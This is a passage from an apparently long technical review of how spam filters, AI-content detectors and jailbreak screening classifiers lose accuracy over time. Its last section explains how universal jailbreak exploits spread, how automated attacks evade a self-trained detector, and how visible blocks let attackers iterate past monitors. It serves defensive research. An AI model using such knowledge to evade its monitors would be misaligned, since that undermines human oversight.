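Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, found little sign of decay. They trained BERT, an older and much smaller language model, on most of a collection of about 67,000 messages from 2012 to 2024, then tested it on Smishtank, a set of scam texts reported by the public and published by other researchers in 2024. After removing duplicates and messages without a clear label, they had 913 scam texts, of which BERT caught 910 (99.67%). Allowing for chance, its true miss rate on messages like these is probably below 1%.

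This appears to contradict the result from Li and colleagues. Broad training data may slow decay, because twelve years of spam from several countries includes many more tactics than 747 English messages. Alternatively, the new messages may have resembled the old ones, so the test involved little drift.

Some evidence supports the second explanation. Salman and colleagues converted each message into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured how similar each new text was to the nearest spam message in their collection, on a scale where 1 is the closest possible match. The average was 0.675, and 852 of the 913 texts scored above 0.5. Only 14.9% scored above 0.8, which suggests that most were new wordings of familiar scams rather than near-copies.

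The dates also overlap. The training collection runs to 2024, and Smishtank appeared in 2024, so some training messages may be newer than some test messages. The result shows that the model works on spam gathered by other people, but not how it would do on spam sent a year or two after its training data ended.

The 61 texts that scored below 0.5 are the best evidence that the model can handle unfamiliar spam. Salman and colleagues say that it also performed well on these. It missed three texts in the whole set, so it caught at least 58 of the 61. But this sample is too small to be conclusive. If all three misses were in it, the true miss rate for unfamiliar spam could be as high as 14%.

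### Missing false alarm rates

Smishtank contains no legitimate messages, so it cannot be used to measure how often the model wrongly flags them. This is a serious gap, because a classifier can reach a very low miss rate by flagging almost everything that looks recent.

Li and colleagues ran into this problem when they trained a model on all of their spam, most of it from 2018–2023, and legitimate messages from 2012 and 2015. The model missed 0.5% of spam and had a false alarm rate of 7.5%. They then added ordinary tweets to the test as stand-ins for legitimate messages, having found that 97% of a sample of 1,000 were harmless. The false alarm rate rose to 70.8%. Including tweets in the training data cut it to 0.7% but raised the miss rate from 0.8% to 3.6%. Tweets differ from text messages, so the 70.8% figure overstates what phone users would experience, but the first model had clearly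 learned too little about what harmless text looks like.

The training collection that Salman and colleagues used may have the same weakness. It combines several earlier collections, and its 40,837 legitimate messages seem to come mostly from two released in 2012 and 2015, while most of its spam seems to be from 2018 or later. This would break TESSERACT's second constraint, because the harmful and harmless items would come from different periods. The model may then have caught nearly all the scam texts in Smishtank partly because they look recent. On a random sample of its own collection, the model had a false alarm rate of 0.3%, but the legitimate messages in that sample were as old as the ones it had trained on. Testing the model on a few thousand legitimate messages from 2024 would show whether this is a real problem.

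Another experiment by Li and colleagues offers evidence on whether broader training data helps. They trained a model without any of the Twitter spam, which made up nearly half of the spam in their test. Its detection rate barely fell, from 99.53% to 99.29%, so training on spam from Weibo and the two old collections was apparently enough for it to detect Twitter spam. But its false alarm rate rose from 7.5% to 13.8%. Again, the model got worse mainly on legitimate messages, which a test on spam alone would have missed.

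### Filters already in use

Salman and colleagues also tested filters that people can install or download. To test phone apps, they sent messages from a new SIM card, so that the sender's reputation could not affect the result, and recorded which messages each app flagged. The best app, Mezo, missed 8.0% of spam. SMS Shield missed 27.4% and VeroSMS 23.7%, both with higher false alarm rates. Of 33 spam-detection models on the sharing site Hugging Face, only 11 would run. The seven most accurate missed between 9.4% and 31.8% of spam.

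Salman and colleagues suggest that old training data may partly explain the downloaded models' misses, but the share due to age is unknown because nobody had tested the same filters on the same kind of messages when the filters were new. The comparison with their own BERT model, which missed 1.1% on this test, is also uneven because that model had trained on messages from the same collection and the others had not. Running all of the models on the 913 Smishtank texts would have been fairer.

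Li and colleagues found in 2024 that the OOPSpam service caught 29.7% of spam texts, and Salman and colleagues found in 2026 that it caught 31.3%. The two teams used different messages, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but they show no sign of decay. OOPSpam is a general text filter and was not built for text messages. It seems never to have been suitable for detecting spam texts, and newer data from its usual sources would probably not fix that.

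### Old and new spam together

The mix of old and new spam may explain why one model can fail on recent messages while another does well. In Fawcett's 2002 archive, constant, seasonal and one-off spam arrived at the same time. The newer text messages have a similar mix. Li and colleagues sorted 2,017 of them by hand into ten categories. Promotions, financial fraud and fake account alerts made up about 81%, while scams about Covid-19 made up 1.4%. The Covid scams could not have appeared in a 2012 collection, but missing all of them would lower a filter's overall detection rate only slightly.

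Broad training data should help most with the constant and seasonal parts, because a collection that spans many years contains earlier examples of them. It offers less protection against a new episode. The overall miss rate can stay low during such an episode even if the filter lets through nearly every message of the new kind, and those messages may be the most harmful. Salman and colleagues came close to measuring this when they separated the 61 unfamiliar texts from the rest. A stronger test would be to train one model on a broad collection and another on a narrow one of the same size, both ending on the same date, and compare their misses on later spam at each level of similarity to the training data. If the broad model did better only because more of the later spam resembled its training data, the two models would miss similar shares at the same level of similarity.

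## Detectors of AI-generated images, audio, video and text

Generated images and text carry traces of the program that made them, and detectors learn to recognise those traces. A typical image generator makes a small version of the picture and then enlarges it, computing the new pixels from their neighbours. This leaves regular dependencies between nearby pixels that differ from those in photographs. A detector can expose them by shrinking an image to half its size, enlarging it again and subtracting the result from the original, which leaves mostly fine detail. *AIGI-26* introduces a detector that does this and also measures the strength of each frequency in the image, because a regular pixel pattern adds strength at particular frequencies.

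A new generator can remove these traces even if its developer never thought about detectors. A different enlarging step leaves a different pattern, and better generators imitate the fine detail of photographs more closely. Resizing or compressing an image can also destroy the traces. Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and colleagues (2026) warn in *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* that detectors tend to memorise the fingerprints of the particular generators they trained on, which soon become obsolete. Pasting a new object into a photograph leaves a boundary around it, but recent AI editors leave none because they redraw the whole image even for a small change.

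In text, the simplest traces are word frequencies. Nakajima and Mizuno built a detector that uses nothing else. For every word, it stores the share of AI-written sentences that contain the word (p_AI) and the share of human-written sentences that do (p_H). The score of a sentence is

Σ log(p_AI / p_H) over the words it contains + Σ log((1 − p_AI) / (1 − p_H)) over the words it lacks

Suppose that 4% of AI-written sentences contain "underscore", compared with 1% of human ones. The detector adds log 4, or about 1.4, to the score of a sentence with the word and subtracts about 0.03 from the score of a sentence without it. If the next model uses "underscore" no more often than people do, fewer of its sentences will gain the 1.4, and its writing will look more human to the detector.

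Language models can differ in style even when they rewrite the same text. Nakajima and Mizuno compared 40 scientific abstracts with rewrites by two models. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick used "we" less often than the original in 28 of the 40 rewrites, while OpenAI's GPT-5 did so in only 7. GPT-5 added em dashes in 13 rewrites and Llama 4 Maverick in none. A detector that had learned to treat infrequent use of "we" as a sign of AI would therefore find that sign of little use on GPT-5's text.

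### Images posted on X

Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026), in *The Synthetic Media Shift*, measured how well existing detectors work on images that people post on social media. Their collection, CONVEX, consists of posts on X that received a Community Note, a correction written by other users. They took about 21,700 images from it, posted from 2023 to 2025, of which half were AI-generated and half were real photographs with misleading captions. Without retraining any of them, they tested three specialised detectors and three general vision-language models, which accept images and text and can be asked whether a picture is real.

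All six caught a smaller share of the generated images as time went on. These are the detection rates they report for four of them:

| Detector | Kind | First half of 2023 | Second half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RINE | Specialised | 74.7% | 39.3% |
| BFree | Specialised | 70.7% | 41.7% |
| Gemma 3 | General | 82.2% | 62.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | General | 61.1% | 45.7% |

False alarm rates stayed fairly stable. Over the whole period, they ranged from 15% for GPT-5-mini to 31% for Gemma 3, which is far too high for a platform to label images automatically.

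The midpoints of the two half-years are 2.5 years apart, so RINE's fall corresponds to a half-life of

h = 2.5 · ln 2 / ln(74.7 / 39.3) ≈ 2.7 years

For BFree, the same calculation gives about 3.3 years. These figures are based on the assumption that a detector loses the same fraction of its detection rate every year, so the rate falls towards zero.

The 2.7-year half-life makes RINE look better than it is, because it assumes that a detector with no value would catch no generated images. A detector that flagged images at random would still catch some, and its detection rate would equal its false alarm rate. RINE's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 54.0%. If each half-year contained equal numbers of real and generated images, its false alarm rate was about 26% at the start and 31% at the end. The gap between its detection rate and its false alarm rate, which measures its advantage over random flagging,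 shrank from 48 percentage points to 8, a half-life of about one year. By late 2025, RINE had kept about a sixth of that advantage, while the 2.7-year figure would suggest it had kept about half of its value.

It is also unclear whether the loss was steady. The number of notes about AI-generated images on X rose after popular tools came out, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o image generator and Google's Nano Banana Pro. Each half-year mixes images from many generators. A detector could fail suddenly on every new generator and still show a smooth decline on X, because people switch to new tools at different times.

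The decline may have causes besides an outdated detector. GPT-5-mini's detection rate also fell, even though its model generation dates from August 2025 and is newer than most of the test images. This suggests that the images themselves became harder to recognise. Alternatively, as Chrysidis and colleagues point out, the general models may have been trained on some of the older images.

The labels are imperfect too. Chrysidis and colleagues assigned them using keyword searches and Gemma 3, which was given each post and its Community Note. When they checked a sample by hand, they agreed with 91% of the labels for AI-generated images and 92% of those for miscaptioned ones. Errors at this rate could lower every detector's score, but are very unlikely to explain a fall of 35 points. They also make Gemma 3's lead less convincing, because the model helped produce the labels used to score it.

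### Retraining on newer generators

*AIGI-26* tested 15 published detectors on images from 14 generators released in 2025 and 12 released in 2026, and most did little better than guessing. Four of those detectors come from papers published in 2026, so a detector can already be out of date when it is published if its training images are old. New generators may not explain all of the failures, though. The researchers re-encoded the images as JPEGs so that file formats would not reveal which ones were AI-generated, and compression can remove the traces that some detectors rely on.

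They then retrained the detectors on 12,660 of the new images, 5% of the collection, and tested them on the rest. Two detectors, AIDE and LTD, improved from about 50% accuracy to 87.1%, so their main problem had been old training data. SAFE and BSF reached only 57.9% and 56.1%. The traces these two detect may be too weak in recent images for retraining to help much, although a larger training set might have given better results.

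Retraining did not make the detectors reliable on other collections. The researchers tested the retrained versions on DailyBench, a 2026 collection that also includes real photographs with AI-edited parts. AIDE's accuracy there was 52.3% and LTD's was 51.9%. LTD had started to make the opposite mistake:

| Version of LTD | Test images | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | *AIGI-26* | 96.3% | 3.7% |
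| Retrained | *AIGI-26* | 2.2% | 23.6% |
| Retrained | DailyBench | 6.0% | 90.1% |

After retraining, LTD flagged nine in ten real images from an unfamiliar source. An operator who checked only the miss rate would have concluded that retraining had fixed it. A retrained detector needs to be tested on new real images as well as new generated ones.

Some designs work much better on new generators. Giakoumoglou and colleagues built a detector called FOX on top of DINOv3, a vision model that learned general features from unlabelled images. They adjusted only a small part of DINOv3 and kept the training brief, to keep the detector from memorising fingerprints. About 98% of the generated images in the training data came from one generator, Gemini 2.0 Flash. On 33 generators absent from the training data, FOX's AUC averaged 96.1, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. On the 14 released since December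 2024, it averaged 93.4.

The loss of 2.7 points understates the gap between older and newer generators, because the average for all 33 generators includes the 14 newest. The other 19 average about 98.1, which makes the gap about 4.7 points. Most of it comes from one generator, FLUX.2 Klein, on which FOX failed almost completely, with an AUC of 53.6. FOX lost little on most of the other new generators, which average about 96.5. An operator whose users had all moved to FLUX.2 Klein could not have detected this failure from an average over generators.

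FOX also did poorly on images from Adobe Firefly, with an accuracy of only 58.7% at the standard threshold. But its AUC was 90.0, meaning it usually scored generated images above real ones, so moving the threshold could fix much of the problem. No threshold would help with FLUX.2 Klein, because the scores of real and generated images overlap almost entirely.

Giakoumoglou and colleagues compared three rules for deciding when to stop training a detector. All three resulting versions had an AUC of 99.9 on held-out images from the training collection. On five generators from another collection, the version chosen with those held-out images scored 95.0, and the version chosen with a separately collected set of images scored 99.7. A nearly perfect score on data like the training data is therefore weak evidence of how well a detector will work on new generators.

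FOX dates from 2026, so these results show how it handles unfamiliar generators, but not how well it will work after years of use. It could also do worse on social media. BFree had an average AUC of 93.3 on 14 generators in the comparison by Giakoumoglou and colleagues. On X, however, Chrysidis and colleagues found that it caught only 53% of generated images and wrongly flagged 28% of real ones, much worse than that AUC would suggest. Images on X have often been compressed and resized, which may explain part of the difference. FOX held up better than the other detectors when Giakoumoglou and colleagues compressed, shrank and blurred the test images, but they did not test it on posts from a social network.

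### Video and audio

CONVEX contains more posts about videos (86,131) than about images (66,135), and about 13% of the video posts involve AI-generated footage. The number of notes about AI-generated video jumped after OpenAI released Sora 2 and Google released Veo 3.1. But Chrysidis and colleagues ran the detectors only on still images. Three of the generators used to test FOX, including Sora 2 and Veo 3, make video, but FOX judges a single image and cannot use motion or sound.

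Neither study tested speech. The half-lives calculated for still images should not be applied to voice or video detectors, which can rely on other traces, such as flicker between frames or unnatural pauses. A new generator might remove those traces earlier or later than the ones in pixels. The rate of decay of a particular voice or video detector is unknown until someone tests that detector on successive generators.

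### AI-rewritten scientific abstracts

For text, Nakajima and Mizuno separated the effect of individual model releases. They had 23 model versions rewrite each of 4,000 abstracts published in the journal PNAS between 2009 and 2018, before ChatGPT existed. The versions came from OpenAI (14), Meta (4) and Alibaba (5) and were released between June 2023 and August 2026. Each version condensed the abstract into bullet points, then expanded them into a new abstract. The main detectors were copies of RoBERTa, a small language model, fine-tuned to tell the originals from the rewrites.

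Detection rates below are at a 1% false alarm rate unless stated otherwise. Detectors trained on the version they were screening had a median detection rate of 99.9% across the 23 versions. Adding earlier versions from the same company to the training data lowered the median only to 99.3%.

Detection was less predictable when the detector had trained only on past versions, as is usual just after a release. Twenty of the 23 versions had a predecessor to train on. For 18 of them, the detection rate stayed above 85%, with a median of 95.4%. It fell to 26.6% for GPT-5 and to 3.8% for Muse-Glimmer, the first model in Meta's Muse family with downloadable weights. A detector trained only on older Llama models had achieved a detection rate of 99.2% on Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's previous version in the study.

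Major redesigns did not always cause detection to fail. Detection still worked after Alibaba moved to the Qwen3 architecture (94.7%) and after Meta switched Llama 4 to a mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network handles each word. Both failures involved models whose vocabulary differed most from their predecessors'.

The failures were not due to one threshold or one kind of detector. This table gives the detection rates of detectors trained on past versions only:

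| Detector | False alarm rate | GPT-5 | Muse-Glimmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.5% | 19.0% | 2.2% |
| RoBERTa | 1% | 26.6% | 3.8% |
| RoBERTa | 5% | 57.9% | 14.0% |
| Word frequencies | 1% | 4.4% | 1.8% |

Accepting five times as many false alarms more than doubled the detection rate for GPT-5, but most Muse-Glimmer rewrites still went undetected. The failures persisted in a smaller experiment with two other rewriting prompts.

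Age alone does not determine how well a detector performs, and the clearest evidence comes from detectors that were never updated. One trained on the June 2023 version of GPT-4 caught at most 0.6% of the rewrites from any OpenAI version since GPT-5, which came out 26 months later. Another, trained on Alibaba's Qwen2.5, still caught 86% of the rewrites by Qwen3.8, released 23 months later. Under a schedule based only on age, both detectors would be retrained at nearly the same age.

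These results come from one journal and one way of using a language model. Many authors ask for lighter edits or revise the output themselves, and detection rates could be lower for such text. The detectors were also trained on exactly the kind of document they later screened, an advantage most operators lack. Four public detectors used without such training each missed more than two-thirds of the rewrites from every model version. Some of those misses were on models from 2023 and 2024, so these tools seem never to have been suitable for this task.

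### Older model versions

Retraining a detector on text from the newest model can cause it to miss text from older ones. Detectors trained on text from any of three OpenAI versions from June 2026 (GPT-5.6 Luna, Sol and Terra) caught at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites.

Detectors failed on older model versions almost as often as on newer ones. Nakajima and Mizuno compared 104 pairs of versions from the same company. In 47 pairs, a detector trained on the older version caught fewer than half of the newer version's rewrites. In 41 pairs, a detector trained on the newer version caught fewer than half of the older version's.

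Journals still need to recognise text from older models, because authors do not all switch to a new model at once and a paper may take months to prepare. An operator who replaces the training data at every release and tests only on the latest model could see a nearly perfect score even though the detector has lost most of its ability to recognise text from older models.

### Separate detectors or one pooled detector

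An operator can cover old and new versions by running a separate detector for each version or by training one detector on all of them. Nakajima and Mizuno tried both with the 23 versions.

Each of the 23 detectors had a false alarm rate of about 1%, but flagging an abstract whenever any one of them did produced false alarms on 11.9% of human-written abstracts, about one in eight. If the detectors' errors had been independent, the figure would have been 1 − 0.99²³, or about 21%. It was lower because some of the errors overlapped.

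They could reduce this by setting a single threshold for the whole screen. To do so, they converted each detector's score into a percentile among human-written abstracts, took the highest of the 23 percentiles for each abstract, and set the threshold so that about 1% of human abstracts exceeded it. The three approaches compare as follows:

| Screen | Human abstracts flagged | Median miss rate, all versions | Miss rate, Muse-Glimmer |
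|---|---|---|---|
| 23 detectors, separate thresholds | 11.9% | under 0.1% | 1.4% |
| 23 detectors, one threshold | 1.1% | 0.7% | 16.4% |
| One pooled detector | 0.8% | 2.8% | 33.8% |

The 23 detectors missed half as many Muse-Glimmer rewrites as the pooled detector, with about the same level of false alarms. But the operator has to run all 23 on every abstract and recalculate the threshold whenever they add a new detector.

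The pooled detector missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites even though it had trained on some of them. Its training data included only one rewrite of each abstract, chosen at random from the 23 versions, and so relatively few from any one model. When Nakajima and Mizuno instead trained it on every available rewrite, it missed 37.9% of Muse-Glimmer's, and its results varied more from run to run. A detector trained on Muse-Glimmer alone missed only 2.6%, so the rewrites were not inherently hard to recognise.

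Pooling training data from several companies did not make the detector reliable at catching rewrites by a new model generation either. A pooled detector trained on all 11 versions that preceded GPT-5 caught 26.7% of GPT-5's rewrites, almost exactly the same share as a detector trained only on OpenAI's earlier versions. Before Muse-Glimmer was added to the training data, pooled detectors covering 12 to 22 versions missed more than half of its rewrites. The 22 separate detectors then available missed 17.8%, but they also raised many more false alarms, so comparing only the miss rates favours them.

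### A commercial detector

Journals and conferences usually buy a detector instead of training one. In 2026 the AI conference NeurIPS ran a commercial detector, Pangram, on submissions to one of its tracks and rejected 178 of them (18.4%) without review. Nakajima and Mizuno tested Pangram 3.3.2 on 400 rewrites from each of the 23 model versions. They counted a rewrite as missed only if Pangram labelled it fully human-written.

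Pangram wrongly flagged one of 5,000 human abstracts. Its miss rate ranged from 6.5% on text from GPT-5 to 79.8% on text from Muse-Glimmer. Some of these misses occur because Pangram's labels use a threshold that keeps false alarms very low, and the operator cannot lower it. But the threshold was the same for every model, so it does not explain why the miss rate varied so much between them.

The variation was not significantly related to release date. GPT-5, which had caused one of the two failures in the detectors trained on past versions, was the easiest model for Pangram to recognise. At the time of the test, GPT-5 was a year old and Muse-Glimmer was about a month old. Pangram's developers do not publish their training data, but they had probably trained on GPT-5's output.

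Pangram also missed 45.2% of the rewrites in the health sciences and 26.5% in the social sciences. A journal's miss rate therefore depends on its field as well as on the models its authors use, so a single published figure may not apply to that journal. Pangram retired version 3.3.2 on 30 September 2026, soon after the test, so the figures do not describe its replacement.

### Age and training coverage

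*LLMTrace* found no sign that newer generators were harder to detect in texts that mix human and AI writing. One of its detectors did better on newer generators, and the other showed no significant trend. Both detectors had an F1 below 0.5 for models with up to 8 billion parameters, which were rare in the training data, compared with above 0.8 for large proprietary models. However, the group of smaller models contained only 32 texts.

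The researchers concluded that a generator's recency did not seem to make its output harder to detect once they considered training coverage. They said a proper test would compare generators of similar size and openness from different dates, which their data did not allow. Their examples of modern generators, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, predate GPT-5, so the result does not contradict the failures Nakajima and Mizuno found.

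In another experiment, *LLMTrace* removed one developer's entire model family from the training data and tested the detector on a model from that family. At a 1% false alarm rate, the detection rate changed from 94.1% to 94.7% for a DeepSeek model, from 93.4% to 93.2% for a Llama model and from 85.9% to 84.6% for a Mistral model. Broad training data seems to have made up for the missing family.

However, the training data included models from the same period, which may write alike. Nakajima and Mizuno found that a detector trained on text from OpenAI's November 2024 version of GPT-4o caught 99.5% of the rewrites by Llama 3.3, which Meta released within weeks of that version. The *LLMTrace* experiment therefore shows that a detector can handle text from an unfamiliar developer, but not from an unfamiliar model generation.

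General-purpose language models can also detect AI text, and they have quickly become better at it. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) asked 72 models to identify who had written a document, without training them for the task. On a sample of 860 documents, accuracy at telling human from AI prose rose from 55% for GPT-4o to 75% for GPT-5.2, released in 2025, and 94% for Claude Fable 5.2, one of the newest models tested.

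On a larger set of 36,427 documents, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of fully AI-generated texts, the same share as Pangram 4.1. It wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human texts, while Pangram flagged none. One of the paper's authors works for Pangram's developer, which would gain little from a finding that a general model can match its product.

Most of the documents came from public datasets, which the models might have seen in training. Desai and colleagues therefore also tested the models on 200 stories from after their training data ended, and accuracy was at most 3.4% lower than on the older fiction. On 1,000 news articles published after every tested model had been released, the leading models agreed with Pangram 93–98% of the time. Nobody knew for certain who had written those articles, so this agreement does not prove that the models or Pangram were right.

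These results show that new detectors can catch up with new generators, but each model was tested only once, on the same set of documents, so the results do not show whether any one detector stays accurate as later generators appear. An operator who uses a general model as a detector also depends on its developer, who may replace or withdraw the model. The operator then has to validate the replacement like any other new classifier.

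General models are weaker on the kind of text that Nakajima and Mizuno studied, in which a person supplies the ideas and an AI rewrites the prose. On such texts in the 860-document sample, Gemini 4 Carbon was 78.6% accurate and Fable 5.2 was 81.2% accurate. Pangram 4.1 has no score for these texts because its developer does not count light AI editing as AI writing, whereas the datasets do. It is therefore unknown whether Pangram 4.1 would catch the Muse-Glimmer rewrites that version 3.3.2 missed.

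Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes argued that a human must have written a text because it contained a date earlier than the first chatbots. When it used this argument on human ideas in AI prose, its accuracy fell from 80.3% to 35.4%. A journal could make the same error with a new manuscript that discusses data from 2015.

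## Classifiers that screen for jailbreaks and misuse

A chatbot's filter can go stale because users find new ways around it, as spammers do with spam filters, or because the developer keeps replacing the model it protects.

*JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) divides a jailbreak into an exploit, which is the wording meant to overcome the model's training to refuse, and a payload, which is the harmful request. A universal exploit works with many payloads, and people share these exploits online, so a new one can soon turn up in many users' prompts.

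A screening classifier is usually a separate, smaller program, which the developer can retrain far more often than the chatbot. It can examine three things:

- **The prompt.** The classifier can block a request before the model writes anything, but it has to recognise the exploit from its wording.
- **The output.** A harmful answer may be recognisable however unusual the prompt was. The model has to start producing the answer first, though, and some harmful answers occur without any jailbreak.
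- **The activations.** These are the numbers that the model computes internally as it processes text. Reading them adds little cost, but only someone with access to the model's internals can do it.

Developers can combine these. The cybersecurity classifiers that Anthropic built for Fable 5 check both requests and outputs.

### Ten months of jailbreaks

The JailbreaksOverTime dataset contains 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts, dated from February to December 2023. The harmless prompts come from WildChat. About 900 of the jailbreaks come from online forums and prompt-sharing sites, and Piet and colleagues checked these by hand. The other 3,000 simulate what people might have used, based on 76 exploits from JailbreakChat, a website where people posted jailbreaks and voted on them. For each day, they drew ten exploits at random, favouring those with the most votes or the fastest-rising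 votes, and added a harmful payload to each.

They then fine-tuned a small language model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, on the first month of data and tested it on the rest without updating it. At a 0.1% false alarm rate, its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months. The frozen malware and text detectors degraded much more, but this increase still means that 550 of every 10,000 jailbreaks would get through instead of 20.

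The rise may not have been gradual. The dataset has about 400 jailbreaks a month, so a 5.5% miss rate means roughly 20 missed prompts. Most of the jailbreaks reuse one of the 76 exploits with a different payload, so one or two unfamiliar exploits could account for all 20. The results are also averaged over 28-day windows, which would smooth out a sudden jump. The average rise of 0.6 percentage points a month is therefore only a rough basis for a re-testing interval.

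The simulation may also make drift look slower than it was, because an exploit that got many votes early in the year keeps appearing in the sample for months, even if people have stopped using it.

### Retraining on the detector's own labels

Human labels are expensive, so Piet and colleagues tried retraining the detector on its own labels. People labelled only the first month of prompts. Each week after that, the current detector labelled all the new prompts, and the researchers added them to the training data as if the labels were correct. They then trained a new detector and used it for the following week.

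At a 0.1% false alarm rate, the frozen detector missed about 4% of jailbreaks over the whole test, and the self-trained one missed 0.3%. A detector retrained every week with correct labels for every prompt also missed 0.3%. In the last month of data, self-training once a month worked as well as once a week.

Self-labelling works here because most of a week's jailbreaks are familiar exploits or close variants. The detector is less confident about the variants but still labels them correctly. Training on them helps it recognise the next week's variants, which may be slightly further from the originals. Miller and colleagues had also retrained their malware detector weekly, but with labels from outside the detector.

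The method did not work well with a weaker initial detector. The table shows miss rates at a 1% false alarm rate, with weekly retraining.

| Detector and starting labels | Never retrained | Retrained on correct labels | Retrained on own labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, one month | 2.0% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Llama 3.2, one week | 2.0% | 0.2% | 2.5% |
| TinyLlama (a smaller model), one month | 6.5% | 0.3% | 5.4% |
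| Llama 3.2 with only a final layer trained, one month | 3.6% | 0.1% | 4.4% |

Correct labels fixed the problem in every row, so these detectors could learn the newer jailbreaks but could not label them reliably. With one week of starting labels, the miss rate rose from 3.3% with monthly retraining to 3.7% with retraining every two months.

The detector also did worse when the researchers tried to save computation by keeping only the half of each week's data it was least sure about. Its miss rate was 2.2% instead of 0.2%. The detector is most likely to mislabel those prompts, and without the easy ones there are fewer correct labels to outweigh the errors.

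These experiments show that self-training on one week of labels can lose nearly all of its benefit, and that an operator cannot discover this from the detector's own labels. They don't prove that such self-training is worse than doing nothing, because most were run only once and the frozen detector's miss rate had a margin of error of about two percentage points.

### Attacks unlike the training data

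A new kind of attack can defeat the detector immediately. Piet and colleagues tested the self-trained detector on jailbreaks from two automated methods that don't appear in the dataset, AutoDAN and GCG. Among the prompts that led a test model to give a harmful response, the detector caught 10% of AutoDAN's and 14% of GCG's. Its detection rate fell by more than 80 percentage points with the change in attack type, compared with about five for the frozen detector over nine months of drift.

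Training a detector on its own labels could make such a failure last longer. If the detector catches 10 of 100 new jailbreaks, the other 90 enter its training data labelled as harmless, and the next version learns to let them through.

To find attacks that the detector misses, the researchers built a monitor that looks at what a prompt does instead of how it is worded. It works in four steps:

1. Select prompts that drew a response flagged as harmful by OpenAI's moderation classifier.
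2. Use a language model to separate the suspected exploit from the payload.
3. Combine the exploit with ten other harmful requests, each about a different kind of harm, and send them to a test model.
4. Flag the prompt if the responses contain at least five kinds of harm.

A universal exploit should work with most of the ten requests, whatever its wording. The monitor caught 51% of the successful AutoDAN prompts and 79% of the successful GCG prompts. On the main dataset, it missed 4.1% of the jailbreaks that produced harmful responses, at a 1% false alarm rate, and its performance did not decline over the ten months.

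The monitor is too slow and expensive to run on every prompt, and it acts only after the model has responded. Its main use is to find new attacks for human analysts, who can add them to the detector's training data. Of the jailbreaks that the self-trained detector missed, 57% had produced a harmful response, and the monitor caught three-quarters of those.

The monitor can go stale too. Its test model was Mistral 7B, and a jailbreak that works on a newer chatbot may fail on Mistral and go unnoticed. Some very long jailbreaks nearly filled Mistral's context window, so Mistral wrote little or nothing and the monitor treated them as harmless. An operator would need to update the test model as the chatbot changes.

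### Limits of the 2023 data

JailbreaksOverTime covers only human-written, universal jailbreaks that fit in a single prompt. It excludes attacks spread over several turns, as well as 1,036 role-play prompts that could not be reused with other payloads. Either kind might drift at a different rate from the jailbreaks it covers.

They also assumed that attackers either didn't know about the detector or didn't adapt to it. An attacker who can see which prompts a filter blocks might defeat it much sooner than these results suggest. They further assumed that the correct label for a prompt never changes, but developers do revise their rules, as Anthropic did for Fable 5.1.

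The low miss rates may partly reflect how the dataset was built. The jailbreaks come mainly from websites and forums, and the harmless prompts from a chatbot's logs. A detector can therefore score well by learning the differences between those sources. In real traffic, both kinds of prompt arrive through the same chat window.

### Guard models on later attacks

Many operators download a guard model, a language model already trained to label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. At a 1% false alarm rate, Meta's PromptGuard missed 13.1% of the jailbreaks in JailbreaksOverTime, compared with 2.0% for the frozen detector that Piet and colleagues trained. Meta released PromptGuard in 2024, after these jailbreaks had appeared, so its age doesn't explain the misses. Like the public detectors of AI-written abstracts, PromptGuard lacked the advantage of training on the same kind of data as the test.

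Newer studies have tested guard models on attacks spread over several turns. *Conf-Guard* (2026) adds a statistical layer, based on conformal prediction, to existing guard models. The operator uses a sample of labelled conversations to set a threshold that should keep the error rate below a chosen limit, but this is guaranteed only if later conversations resemble the sample. The system was fairly robust when tested on three attack strategies that were new to it, but the error rate sometimes exceeded the limit, for example when Llama Prompt Guard 2 was the underlying classifier. Some of the study's other tests used only 5 to 100 conversations to set the threshold, so an operator might be able to reset it soon after a new attack appears.

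Detectors for chatbots that accept images perform much better against some types of attack than others. *SelfGuard* (2026) tested HiddenDetect, a detector that reads a model's activations, on several collections of attacks that combine text and images. Its AUC was 0.95 on the easiest collection and 0.66 on the hardest, where the image and the text can each be harmless alone but harmful together.

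Both studies varied the kind of attack, not its date. They support the view that validity depends on distance from the training data, but an operator cannot use them to estimate how much a guard model degrades per month.

### Visible blocks and hidden monitoring

When a filter blocks a request, the attacker learns that the attempt failed. According to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the commentator thezvi, Anthropic had planned at the launch of Fable 5 to limit help with building rival AI models without telling the user, and estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. After many complaints, it agreed within 48 hours to make these interventions visible. It warned that visible safeguards are easier to work around, so keeping them robust would mean more false alarms until the classifiers improved.

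Anthropic also uses a monitor that doesn't block anything. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, in which a hidden instruction asks Claude to assess each conversation after responding. On Fable 5, at a 1% false alarm rate, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement with the stronger classifier, so they don't account for misuse that both missed.

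The method works much less well as a real-time filter. According to Anthropic's figures, cited in a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), blocking based on self-assessment reduced attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%, because they could see what triggered a block and try again. Anthropic therefore keeps the assessments hidden and groups the flags by account every night, so a persistent user may be caught even if the monitor misses some of their conversations. A classifier that performs well on recorded conversations, where attackers can't adapt to it, can still perform poorly against someone who keeps trying.

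Self-assessment seems to generalise well to new kinds of harm. According to 凤凰网, when Anthropic removed all examples of cyberattacks or financial fraud from the training data, detection of the missing category barely fell. This test differs from the one with AutoDAN and GCG. A model may recognise fraud as harmful without examples of it in the classifier's training data, yet miss fraud disguised by an unfamiliar exploit.

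### Updating a deployed filter

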